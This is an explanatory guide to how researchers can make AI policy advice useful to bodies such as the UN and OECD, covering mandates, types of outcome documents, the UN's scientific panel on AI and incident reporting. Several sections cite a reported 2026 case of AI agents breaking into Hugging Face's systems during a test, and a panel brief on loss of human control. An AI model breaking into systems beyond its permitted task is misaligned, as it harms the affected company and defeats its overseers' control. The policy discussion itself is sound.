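# How expert advice on AI policy can be made useful to intergovernmental bodies

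## How intergovernmental bodies take advice on AI

Intergovernmental bodies are organisations and forums in which member governments make the decisions. Examples include the United Nations (UN) General Assembly and the Council of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy economies. For more than ten years, such bodies have discussed artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers have sent them reports, briefings, written submissions and proposed wording. Some of these researchers study long-term AI risk, meaning possible severe harm from AI systems more capable than today's, including loss of human control. Nobody knows how likely such harm is or when it might come, which makes it a difficult subject for bodies that can act only when their members agree.

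Intergovernmental bodies receive plenty of advice on AI. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others, in Geneva in July 2026. Organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). They were competing for the attention of a small number of diplomats and officials. To be heard in such a process, an adviser needs to know what those people can and cannot decide.

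### Who decides and who drafts

Governments make the decisions in intergovernmental bodies. Experts, companies and charities may speak at many meetings, but they have no vote. The secretariat, the body's permanent staff, has no vote either, although its officials write the background papers and often the first drafts. For a large UN negotiation, the president of the General Assembly usually appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, who consult the other governments, write a draft and revise it until enough governments can accept it. The Global Dialogue has two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. At a summit outside the UN, the host government is normally in charge of drafting.

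Staff can act only within a mandate, which is a decision by member governments that authorises a particular task. A sympathetic official cannot open a new programme just because a researcher has made a good case for it. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the Global Digital Compact (the agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024), told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that critics often call the UN reactive because it can take up an issue only when its members have reached sufficient consensus. She regards AI as a partial exception. Discussion at the UN began in 2013, when an independent expert reporting to the Human Rights Council raised the issue of autonomous weapons.

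The main bodies that now work on AI are these:

- The UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, created both the Global Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), 40 experts who assess evidence.
- The UN Security Council deals with threats to peace, and in Dwan's view it has followed the UN's debate on AI rather than led it.
- The Human Rights Council, also part of the UN, has passed resolutions on AI and human rights since 2019.
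- The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially inhumane arms, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.
- UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, produced a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.
- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency, organises the AI for Good summit in Geneva.
- The OECD keeps a set of AI principles, which its members first adopted in 2019.
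- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, negotiated a binding treaty on AI.
- A series of AI summits has moved from Bletchley Park (2023) to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi (February 2026), and gave rise to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by independent experts.

In November 2026 the UN and Barbados added a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown.

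### What the bodies produce

The resulting documents differ greatly in who endorses them and what they oblige anyone to do, though news reports tend to call them all "agreements".

| Output | Who stands behind it | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Convention (treaty) | The states that sign and then ratify it | Legally binding on the states that have ratified it |
| UN General Assembly resolution | The member states, by consensus or vote | A recommendation to governments, but binding inside the UN, where it can create bodies and give staff tasks |
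| OECD or UNESCO recommendation | The members of the organisation | No legal duty to comply, though members expect one another to carry it out |
| Summit declaration | The governments that endorse it | A political promise |
| Chair's summary | The chair or host alone | Commits nobody else |

A document's legal force is a poor guide to how much it will change. The UK, the US and the EU have signed the Council of Europe's treaty, yet Computer Weekly's *UN body urges ‘globally inclusive and distributed’ AI governance* notes complaints that the treaty lacks means of enforcement and leaves loopholes. General Assembly resolution 79/325 obliges no government to do anything about AI systems. But the OECD's *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) records that governments used it to set up the Panel in August 2025, after negotiating among themselves, and the Panel has been producing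 reports since. A resolution has a preamble, which gives reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs, which decide, request or recommend, and it was the operative paragraphs that created the Panel.

Summit declarations can attract wide support because they commit their supporters to little. According to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026), 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration, whose main instruments are voluntary and non-binding.

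A chair's summary is easy to mistake for a declaration, especially when one meeting produces both. The countries attending the Bletchley Park summit agreed a declaration on 1 November 2023, but the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is a statement by the UK government alone. The ITU's governance meeting of July 2025 drew participants from around 170 countries, and its outcome was a summary in the name of its two co-chairs, the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). An adviser whose proposal appears in such a summary has persuaded the chair, or at least been heard, but can't conclude from the summary that any government agrees.

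### The example of incident reporting

The path of advice is easier to follow with an example, here a proposed international scheme for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, which are events that could have done serious harm but did not. A developer or government that learned of an incident or near miss would report it in a common format, and other governments would receive the lessons. Much of the design is undecided, including how serious an event must be, whether the duty falls on companies or states, who may read the reports, and whether reporting is voluntary.

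In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, during an internal test of the agents' cybersecurity skills. The Panel reported on the case to the General Assembly in September. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports the experts' warning that, although this attack was eventually stopped, there is no assurance that people can reliably control such agents today.

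Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, asked at Bridgetown whether an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country, and answered yes. A small country in that position would want to know what the agent had done elsewhere, but it might have nobody to act on the answer. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, counts about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A reporting scheme that only sends out alerts would therefore help some members much more than others.

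### Six levels of uptake

Uptake is any traceable use of advice by a body, from a sentence in a speech to a programme with staff and a budget. It helps to distinguish six levels: mention, framing, adopted text, mandate, money and action. These levels are a working scale, not an established measure.

Many more countries now mention AI at the UN General Assembly, but a mention requires no action from them. Gill told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* (2026), that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches there in September 2026, up from close to 50 a year earlier and three in 2017. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has mentioned incident reporting, listing the sharing of lessons from serious incidents among the aims of the Bridgetown summit, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

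Framing is a change in how governments describe the problem. Dwan told Goldberg that AI safety met resistance during the talks on the Global Digital Compact, partly from developing countries that suspected it was a pretext for denying them the technology. She now sees growing agreement that governments should discuss safety and risk management. No single adviser can claim credit for such a shift, but it improves the prospects of a proposal for incident reporting.

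Adopted text is wording that governments have accepted. Incident reporting reached this level at the Seoul summit, though only in weak form. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists monitoring AI harms and safety incidents among the steps that signatories "may" take. Such wording is mostly useful in later negotiations, because diplomats more readily accept what their governments have accepted before.

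Governments assign a task by giving a mandate, as they did for the Panel in Resolution 79/325. Costa Rica's request on incident reporting at the Global Dialogue was more modest. According to the UN's transcript, its delegate proposed progress on shared terminology and "interoperable incident reporting", among other things, before the 2027 meeting. The Bridgetown hosts also included cross-border reporting of serious incidents in their closing call, but the call gave nobody a new task. The Berliner Zeitung describes it as a political appeal and not an agreement, and dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes Guterres describing it as a call for member states "to begin discussions".

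Funding is a separate problem, and mandates can go unfunded for years. Guterres has proposed a global fund to build countries' AI capacity, with an initial target of about three billion dollars in pledges. The Bridgetown text does not name any donors.

Action, the last level, means that the work happens and people outside the meeting could notice it. For incident reporting, companies or governments would file reports, and others would change a safeguard because of them. A recommendation can reach this level. The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed a scientific panel in 2024, and two years later the Panel was presenting findings to the General Assembly.

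Ideas do not always move up through these levels in order. The Seoul wording on incidents came well before the change of framing that Dwan describes, and the proposed fund had a target sum before it had any contributors.

### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard and elsewhere studied how science informs decisions about water, farming and fisheries. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), they argued that efforts to inform such decisions are more likely to work when the information is at once salient, credible and legitimate. They found it too simple to assume, as researchers usually do, that good science is what makes advice count. Their longer working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), explains what they mean by the three terms.

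Salience, or relevance, means that the information bears on a choice the decision-maker faces. Information that comes too early, too late or at the wrong scale is not salient. Credibility is the audience's belief that the work is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Most officials cannot check this themselves, so they go by who took part, which organisations backed the work and how it was done. Legitimacy is the audience's belief that the process was fair and took account of the audience's interests and circumstances. All three are judgements by an audience, so one government may find a text credible and fair while another finds it neither.

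Cash and colleagues also claim that each quality has a threshold, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s was a large scientific effort, but its intended readers, the parties to the UN's biodiversity convention, largely ignored it because the assessors had pursued questions that interested those governments little. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took great care over credibility in its early years, but participants from developing countries still began to question its work because it included few scientists from their part of the world.

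Improving one quality of expert advice can weaken another, as happened in maize breeding. Plant breeders in the international research system kept farmers out of their trials because involving them would have made the experiments harder to standardise and the results easier to attack. The science stayed credible, but the new varieties did not suit local conditions, lacked the taste and storage qualities farmers wanted, and were developed without giving farmers a say. The maize and wheat research centre in Mexico later began testing ways to involve farmers, which meant giving up some experimental control.

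Experts drafting an incident-reporting proposal face a similar choice. If they invite officials and AI companies to help define a "serious" incident, the definition will probably fit what ministries can handle and what companies can detect. Outside scientists may then suspect that the companies made the definition narrow enough to exclude their own failures. If the experts write the definition alone, they avoid that suspicion but risk producing one that no ministry can apply.

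The conflict can be avoided. Farmers in south-west Nebraska draw their water from a shrinking aquifer. They and state managers chose which questions to study with a computer model of the aquifer, such as what would happen if pumping were capped. Scientists built the model and had it peer-reviewed, and local officials who answered to both sides carried messages between them. Under the same division of labour, governments would say what they need to learn from incident reports, and independent experts would work out which events would provide that information.

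This framework draws on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on eruption warnings. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses nearly the same three qualities to study advice inside an intergovernmental body. But these are case studies without a comparison group, and Cash and colleagues say that thresholds exist without saying where they lie. Any failure can therefore be explained afterward by concluding that one quality was too low. The framework is more useful as a checklist before sending advice than as a way to predict what will happen to it.

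### How much is known about giving advice

There is no shortage of tips for researchers who want to influence policy. Oliver and Cairney, in *The dos and don’ts of influencing policy* (2019), collected them systematically. Between 30 June and 3 August 2018 they searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, along with selected journals and websites, for publications that told academics or policymakers how to deal with each other better. They ended up with 86, the oldest from 1971. Most were blogs, letters and editorials. The advice came down to eight recommendations:

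1. Do high-quality research.
2. Make it relevant and readable.
3. Understand how policymaking works.
4. Be accessible to policymakers, and engage with them routinely and humbly.
5. Choose between advocating a course of action and acting as an "honest broker" of the evidence.
6. Build relationships with policymakers, and agree ground rules.
7. Be entrepreneurial, or find someone who is.
8. Keep asking whether to engage at all, and whether it is working.

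Few people would object to any single item on the list, but the list is hard to follow because some of the advice conflicts. Some publications urge academics to make simple, definitive statements, and others tell them to convey complexity. A researcher who proposes incident reporting would follow the first advice by telling ministers flatly that near misses are going unreported, and the second by admitting that nobody outside the companies knows how many there are. Some authors treat influence on policy as a duty of academics on public salaries, while others warn that academics who pursue it lose the independence that makes people listen to them. Authors even disagree about whether academics should speak beyond their own specialism, which makes them more useful but easier to discredit.

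Oliver and Cairney's more serious finding is that the people offering these tips drew mostly on their own careers, seldom on evaluations, and often cited one another, sometimes repeating the same phrases. In a blog post on the review, *Beware the well-intentioned advice of unusually successful academics*, Oliver and Cairney (2019) add that the tips will mainly suit people who, like the advice-givers, are confident in policy settings and already have access to them. It may also matter that people who did the same things without success rarely write guides. Oliver and Cairney grant that many of the tips may be sensible in particular settings, but nobody had tested them well enough to say which ones, or where.

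Newer work has enlarged the literature more than it has settled the question. In *What works to promote research-policy engagement?* (2022), Oliver, Hopkins, Cairney and colleagues looked for organisations that promote contact between researchers and policymakers, and for evidence of what their activities achieve, about which they say little is known. A summary by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, ANZSOG (2024), concludes that uncoordinated engagement probably does harm by wasting time and losing goodwill. The largest review so far, *What factors influence evidence use in policy?* (2026), found 2,199 studies from 2012 to 2022. Mouthaan, writing for the OECD, attributes it to Oliver and colleagues and says their first such review, in 2014, covered 145 studies. The studies most often report the relevance of the evidence as a factor, which fits the argument of Cash and colleagues.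 However, frequent reporting does not prove that a factor causes evidence to be used, and only 379 of the 2,199 studies evaluated an attempt to improve its use.

*What works to increase the use of evidence for policy decision-making* (Nduku, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025), a review awaiting publication by the Campbell Collaboration, included 164 studies, but only 18 compared outcomes with what would have happened without the intervention. Its scope included staff of multilateral organisations as well as national officials. Training showed promise in improving policymakers' skills. Easier access to evidence had small positive effects but did not necessarily make officials better at interpreting it. Research briefs on their own rarely changed beliefs. Most of these findings rest on one or two studies each.

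A guide to advising the UN or the OECD can be firm about who drafts a resolution and what a mandate allows, because these are matters of record. Claims that a certain wording, meeting or moment makes advice more likely to be taken up are much weaker, because they rest largely on cases that someone chose to write up, often because they ended well. An adviser can reasonably act on such claims as they would on an experienced colleague's advice, expecting some of them to be wrong.

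## Choosing between assessing evidence and recommending action

An adviser has to decide what kind of advice to give before drafting anything. Someone working on incident reporting could assess the evidence, explaining what researchers know about AI incidents and how much of that knowledge depends on voluntary disclosure by companies. They could lay out options, such as voluntary, compulsory or confidential reporting, and estimate what each would cost. Or they could argue for a single action, such as requiring AI companies by law to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days. The choice is hard to reverse, because an official who first knew the adviser as a campaigner may distrust a neutral paper from them later.

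### Honest brokers and issue advocates

The usual terms for this choice come from *The Honest Broker* (2007), by the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. Pielke describes four roles and illustrates them with a visitor looking for somewhere to eat in an unfamiliar town. An issue advocate names one restaurant and urges the visitor to go there. An honest broker describes all the restaurants so that the visitor can choose by taste and budget. A science arbiter answers the visitor's factual questions, as a hotel concierge might. A pure scientist explains nutrition and leaves the visitor to decide where to eat.

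An advocate narrows the range of choices, while an honest broker widens or clarifies it. Pielke considers both roles respectable but objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts present a political preference as though science required it. A researcher who writes that "the evidence shows governments must create an incident register" is doing this. Evidence could show that companies conceal near misses, but whether a register is worth its cost and its intrusion on companies also depends on what people value.

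Pielke adds that facts settle a decision only when people already agree about what they want. People in the path of a tornado all want to survive, so they mainly need to know where it is heading. Governments discussing AI want different things from it, including growth, security and access to the technology. An accurate report on AI incidents won't settle how they should rank these goals.

Each role has a drawback. Any government, even one that opposes regulation, can accept an assessor's findings because doing so commits it to nothing, but for the same reason it may not act on them. Laying out options helps officials who see the problem but don't know what is possible. However, it requires knowledge of law, cost and rival opinions that one researcher seldom has, which is why Pielke thought a committee with varied views was better suited to it. An advocate gives diplomats wording they can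 copy into a draft, but a government that dislikes the wording gains a reason to doubt the evidence behind it.

### Four ways to organise expert advice

Four bodies show how these roles work in practice. The table compares who controls each of them.

| Body | Who appoints the experts | Who sets the questions | Who approves the text | Length of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel (IPCC) | A bureau of scientists, elected by governments, chooses authors, mostly from government nominations | Governments, which agree the outline | Governments, line by line for the summary | Six to seven years |
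| International AI Safety Report | The UK government appointed the chair, who leads the writers | The chair and writers, within the task set at Bletchley Park | The chair and writers | About a year |
| The Panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The Panel, within resolution 79/325 | The Panel | A year, with briefs in between |
| The Advisory Body | The Secretary-General | The Secretary-General's terms of reference, then the members | The members | Under a year, once only |

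At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments agree on an outline, scientists write the chapters, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the authors, who can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. The governments accept the chapters themselves without editing them. The procedure is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it in the next climate negotiation.

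Oweke (2026), in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, writes that an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, while its biodiversity counterpart's takes three. He adds that IPCC approval has become harder as climate change has grown more politicised. A cycle as long as the IPCC's would be too slow for AI. An assessment that began six years before the Hugging Face attack would have started when GPT-3, an early text generator from OpenAI, was new.

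The International AI Safety Report assesses evidence without making policy recommendations, and it does not need governments' approval. Around 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, named representatives to an advisory panel, whose members can comment on drafts but cannot veto them. Governments backed the idea of the report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The UK government appointed the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. An interim edition came out before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before a summit.

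Bengio presented the latest edition of the report in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records that he singled out the rapid rise of AI agents, which can use passwords and the internet while people watch them less closely. No treaty or UN resolution obliges any government to receive the report, so it depends on summit hosts for an audience.

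The Advisory Body was free to recommend action. The Secretary-General appointed its 39 members in October 2023, and they delivered seven recommendations in September 2024, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund. Governments adopted the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact that same month, which they found easier than repeating the Advisory Body's criticism of powerful firms. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, writes that its warnings about a few companies holding most AI capability were largely missing from the Compact.

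The Panel is therefore a product of advocacy in Pielke's sense, since a review of the scientific literature would not have led governments to appoint 40 experts unless someone had proposed a panel. One success doesn't prove that recommending works better than assessing, and the Advisory Body had an advantage that few outside advisers have, because it worked for the Secretary-General while governments were already negotiating the Compact.

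When António Guterres opened the Panel's first meeting in March 2026, he called the Advisory Body's work "policy-oriented" and the new Panel's work scientific, a foundation for others to build on (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

### What governments wrote into the Panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly set the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* of the Panel (2025). Its members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They are to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and thematic briefs when they see a need. They assess existing research rather than conduct their own. Military uses of AI are outside their remit.

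Candidates applied through an open call, and governments could also nominate people. The Secretary-General then proposed a list for the General Assembly to appoint, with no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members elected Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

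No government approves the Panel's findings, and this was a deliberate choice. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that the bloc wanted governments to have a light supervisory link to the Panel and a larger part in nominating experts. The richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. When the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, Denmark's representative said that the EU had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, stressed their full inclusion and said that their flexibility did not mean they had given up their priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

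The two sides could not agree on detailed working rules, so they left them out of the resolution, which Oweke calls vague "out of political expediency". At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The Panel has no such plenary, and governments have no say over the wording of what it writes. They can still question its co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year, and they can change its terms or close it down. They may decide whether it continues when they review the Compact in 2027.

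The appointment of the Panel's members was more contentious than the resolution. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian state institutions and a state-owned bank.

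American allies in Europe and Asia voted to approve the Panel, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Two scientists from the United States serve on the Panel, although their government voted against it. After the vote, the UK's representative urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement, which governments had not settled.

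### Company ties and the Panel's staff

Governments agreed much more readily that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. But Oweke points out that four of the 40 members hold their main posts at such companies in the United States, and he doubts that the Panel can keep their employers' influence out. The resolution bars UN employees from membership but has no equivalent rule for employees of AI companies. One argument for admitting them is that much of the knowledge about the most advanced systems exists only inside these firms. Four members cannot outvote the other 36, but in a group that works by consensus, a few determined objectors may be enough to soften the wording.

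Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so. The resolution does not specify who should judge a declared conflict or whether the public may see the declarations. Governments gave the Panel no new money from the UN budget and invited voluntary contributions, which must be made public. The secretariat has named the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body, as donors. Ahmed (2026) alleges in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses, and reports that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest. Publishing each member's declaration would let readers judge such claims.

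Governments also worried about the UN's own influence. UN agencies compete for AI mandates and shrinking donations, and Oweke says governments therefore wanted UN staff to give only administrative and logistical help. Governments were also unwilling to hand the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but that office now coordinates it, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the staff's role as logistical and administrative, plus "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". It adds that the staff do not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

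### The first report and the first brief

The Panel's members first met in March 2026 and published their first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened. By then they had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Three people from the UN University helped with editing and drafting and answered to the Panel on content, while nine officials from other UN bodies acted as rapporteurs.

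The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, from the economy and human rights to security and child safety. The panel's members express "broad consensus" on the report, but none has to endorse every point. According to the report's page, its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

The Panel found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, including laws, standards and voluntary commitments, but little evidence of what they achieve in practice. This is the report's most useful finding for an adviser on incident reporting. The adviser can cite it to show that nobody has established which instruments work, but not as proof that incident reporting does.

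The Panel's members chose the Hugging Face attack as the subject of their first thematic brief. They released it on 21 September, about two months after the attack, as an "advance unedited version" that they would update later. Oweke had noted in June, before any thematic briefs had appeared, that they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. This lets the Panel give ministers a finding quickly, while they still remember the event. But a serious error in a brief would damage the Panel's reputation as much as one in a long report, and a correction would probably reach fewer people than the original.

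The page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, shows how close experts can come to a recommendation without making one. The Panel observes that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It then reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as "possible options for decision-makers". A diplomat could use these passages to make most of the case for international incident reporting, though an opponent could fairly reply that the Panel never asked for it. In Pielke's terms, the brief is closer to honest brokering than to pure assessment.

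Because the Panel only reviews existing material, its members relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed and on an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. If the companies had disclosed nothing, the Panel would have had little to assess. An incident-reporting scheme would give the Panel evidence as well as warn governments.

### Whether an assessment can be neutral

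The Panel's members promise a "balanced" analysis, meaning one that weighs evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. McNeil objects that such balance does not remove politics, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a risk or an opportunity and which kinds of governance deserve attention. He thinks the Panel shares an assumption found in UN texts since 2019, that the worldwide spread of AI is necessary and that the main problem is countries being left out of it. He argues that faster adoption would make poorer countries more dependent on the companies whose dominance the Panel describes.

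McNeil is right that choosing what to include is political. Governments excluded military AI, for example, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is. An incident-reporting scheme would raise the same difficulty. Defining "serious incident" to cover escaped agents but not chatbots that worsen a user's mental illness would involve a judgement about whose harm matters.

The findings are still more than opinions. The preliminary report has nearly 400 references, and a reader who would have picked other topics can check whether the cited studies support what the Panel wrote. McNeil also faults the Panel for failing to recommend reforms that would redistribute control over computing power, data and talent, but its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, so this is a complaint about the mandate. His objection does have force on the question of who selects the topics. At the IPCC, governments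 help define the questions, whereas the Panel's members largely choose for themselves and have not had to defend their choice to anyone in advance.

The line between assessing and prescribing is also less clear in the Panel's writing than in its mandate. In the preliminary report, its members call platforms for dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists "critical", and describe one based at the UN as a "promising option". Some governments would regard that as a recommendation in favour of the organisation that provides the Panel's staff. Journalists blur the line further. A UN News article carried by Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), uses "calls for" in its headline, although the Panel had presented the September brief it covers as containing no recommendations.

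### Whether consensus understates risk

Other critics fear that expert panels are too mild. If many experts must accept a sentence, the most cautious among them may decide how strong it can be. The best-known argument of this sort concerns climate science. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) proposed that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama" because professional norms punish alarm more than understatement. One of its examples is the IPCC's 2007 projection of sea-level rise, which left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the IPCC thought the research too immature to give a number.

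The same thing could happen with long-term AI risk, where most of the evidence is new and the worst outcomes have never occurred. So far the Panel's language has not been especially timid. In July its members wrote that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. Their consensus rule probably helps, because a member who dislikes a sentence can let it stand without endorsing it, whereas a government delegate at the IPCC has to agree to the wording. The Panel's mandate also lets it record disagreement instead of reporting only an average view.

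Several members want calmer language than some AI researchers use. At the launch of the September brief, Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive and member of the Panel, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Ressa and Bengio also argued for a more careful discussion. Bengio, who has warned publicly about loss of control for years, said that if advocates simply shout, their opponents can shout just as loudly. His reason does not depend on anyone's employer, which matters because sceptics may discount Barral's call for calm on the grounds that she works for an AI company.

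It is reasonable to suspect, from how committees behave, that the Panel understates the risk of severe loss of control, but nobody can yet tell whether it does. Climate scientists can compare old projections with later measurements of temperature or sea level. No comparable measurement exists for severe loss of control, and the Panel declined to estimate its probability.

### Whether independence costs relevance

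According to Oweke, too much government involvement damages a scientific body's credibility, while complete isolation makes its findings irrelevant to the people meant to use them. Cash and colleagues described the same kind of conflict, and the Panel's designers mostly resolved it in favour of credibility.

Suppose that in 2027 a government opposes a paragraph on incident reporting. Its ambassador could truthfully say that the Panel's findings are interesting but do not reflect the views of member states. At a climate negotiation, an ambassador would find it more awkward to disown a summary that their own government had approved.

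The Panel's supporters can answer that it has other ways of staying relevant. Its members come from every region, present their annual report at the Global Dialogue, and have said they will take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and accept new tasks from governments. They also work quickly, which matters to a minister who needs advice this year. It is also unclear whether a stronger role for governments would have won over the United States, which objected to the UN working in this area at all. Line-by-line approval might only have given the United States, or any other government with an interest in AI companies, a chance to delay the text.

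There is too little experience to settle the question yet. The Panel has produced one report and one brief, and the governments that praised its independence have not had to act on a finding they disliked. Their negotiations over what to put into the review of the Compact will be a fairer test.

### When an assessor also campaigns

In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee advanced AI models. They wanted models to be isolated from outside networks during tests, independent supervision of those tests, and a register of significant cybersecurity incidents that would eventually become public. Bengio signed the letter, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Only weeks earlier, the Panel he co-chairs had described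 incident reporting in other industries without recommending it for AI.

Resolution 79/325 does not forbid this. Members serve in a personal capacity, and a rule that silenced them would deprive the public of well-informed opinions. The letter's signatories are also open about advocating, as Pielke asks advocates to be. But audiences judge people as well as documents. Even if every sentence of the brief is sound, a government that opposes international oversight can now say that the Panel's co-chair had already reached his conclusion.

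The response to the letter shows how easily arguments about what the facts mean can be confused with arguments about the remedy when one document presents both. An assessment can avoid this by making no demand. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, disputed the need for a remedy, replying that the EU's AI Act already gives enough protection. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign, disputed what the facts meant, calling the incidents engineering failures and no evidence of an existential threat.

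An independent researcher is not bound by the Panel's mandate and can take on more than one of these roles, provided that each document keeps to one. On incident reporting, the researcher could publish a study of the lessons of past AI incidents and how many went unreported, written so that an opponent of regulation could accept it. The study could reach the Panel, which reviews existing research and may consult outside experts informally. A separate paper, labelled as a proposal, could then argue for a particular scheme and go to governments that might sponsor it. Where possible, different people should sign the two papers. Otherwise, the researcher should state the connection on the first page of each, because a diplomat who discovers it later is likely to trust both less.

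## Stating an uncertain long-term risk so that governments can use it

Governments can learn from studies of past AI incidents what has happened, but they will also want to know what might happen next. Nobody can predict long-term AI risk precisely. A researcher can still make a forecast useful by showing which parts rest on observation and what would prove the rest wrong.

### The evidence dilemma

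In July 2026 the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described the basic problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but research lags behind the technology, so the evidence may arrive too late to help. UN News (2026) explained the dilemma to the public slightly differently, warning that the technology may have changed by the time enough evidence exists. These are separate problems, because a finding can arrive too late to prevent a harm, or arrive in time but describe systems that companies have already replaced.

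The case for acting early is that waiting for clear evidence could be dangerous, since clear evidence that people cannot stop an AI system might be a system they have already failed to stop. Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). António Guterres said in the same press release that the consequences of waiting were getting worse. At the launch, he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

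Bengio has also put his name to a case for waiting. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that governments which act too early may entrench measures that do not work. Once a ministry has hired staff and written legal duties around one kind of AI system, it will find them hard to abandon. Suppose governments had designed an incident-reporting scheme in 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot. The form might have had several boxes for false or offensive answers but none for an agent that breaks into another company's computers. Early rules can also conflict. The Panel found that some countries have already passed AI laws that contradict one another, which adds to the cost of complying.

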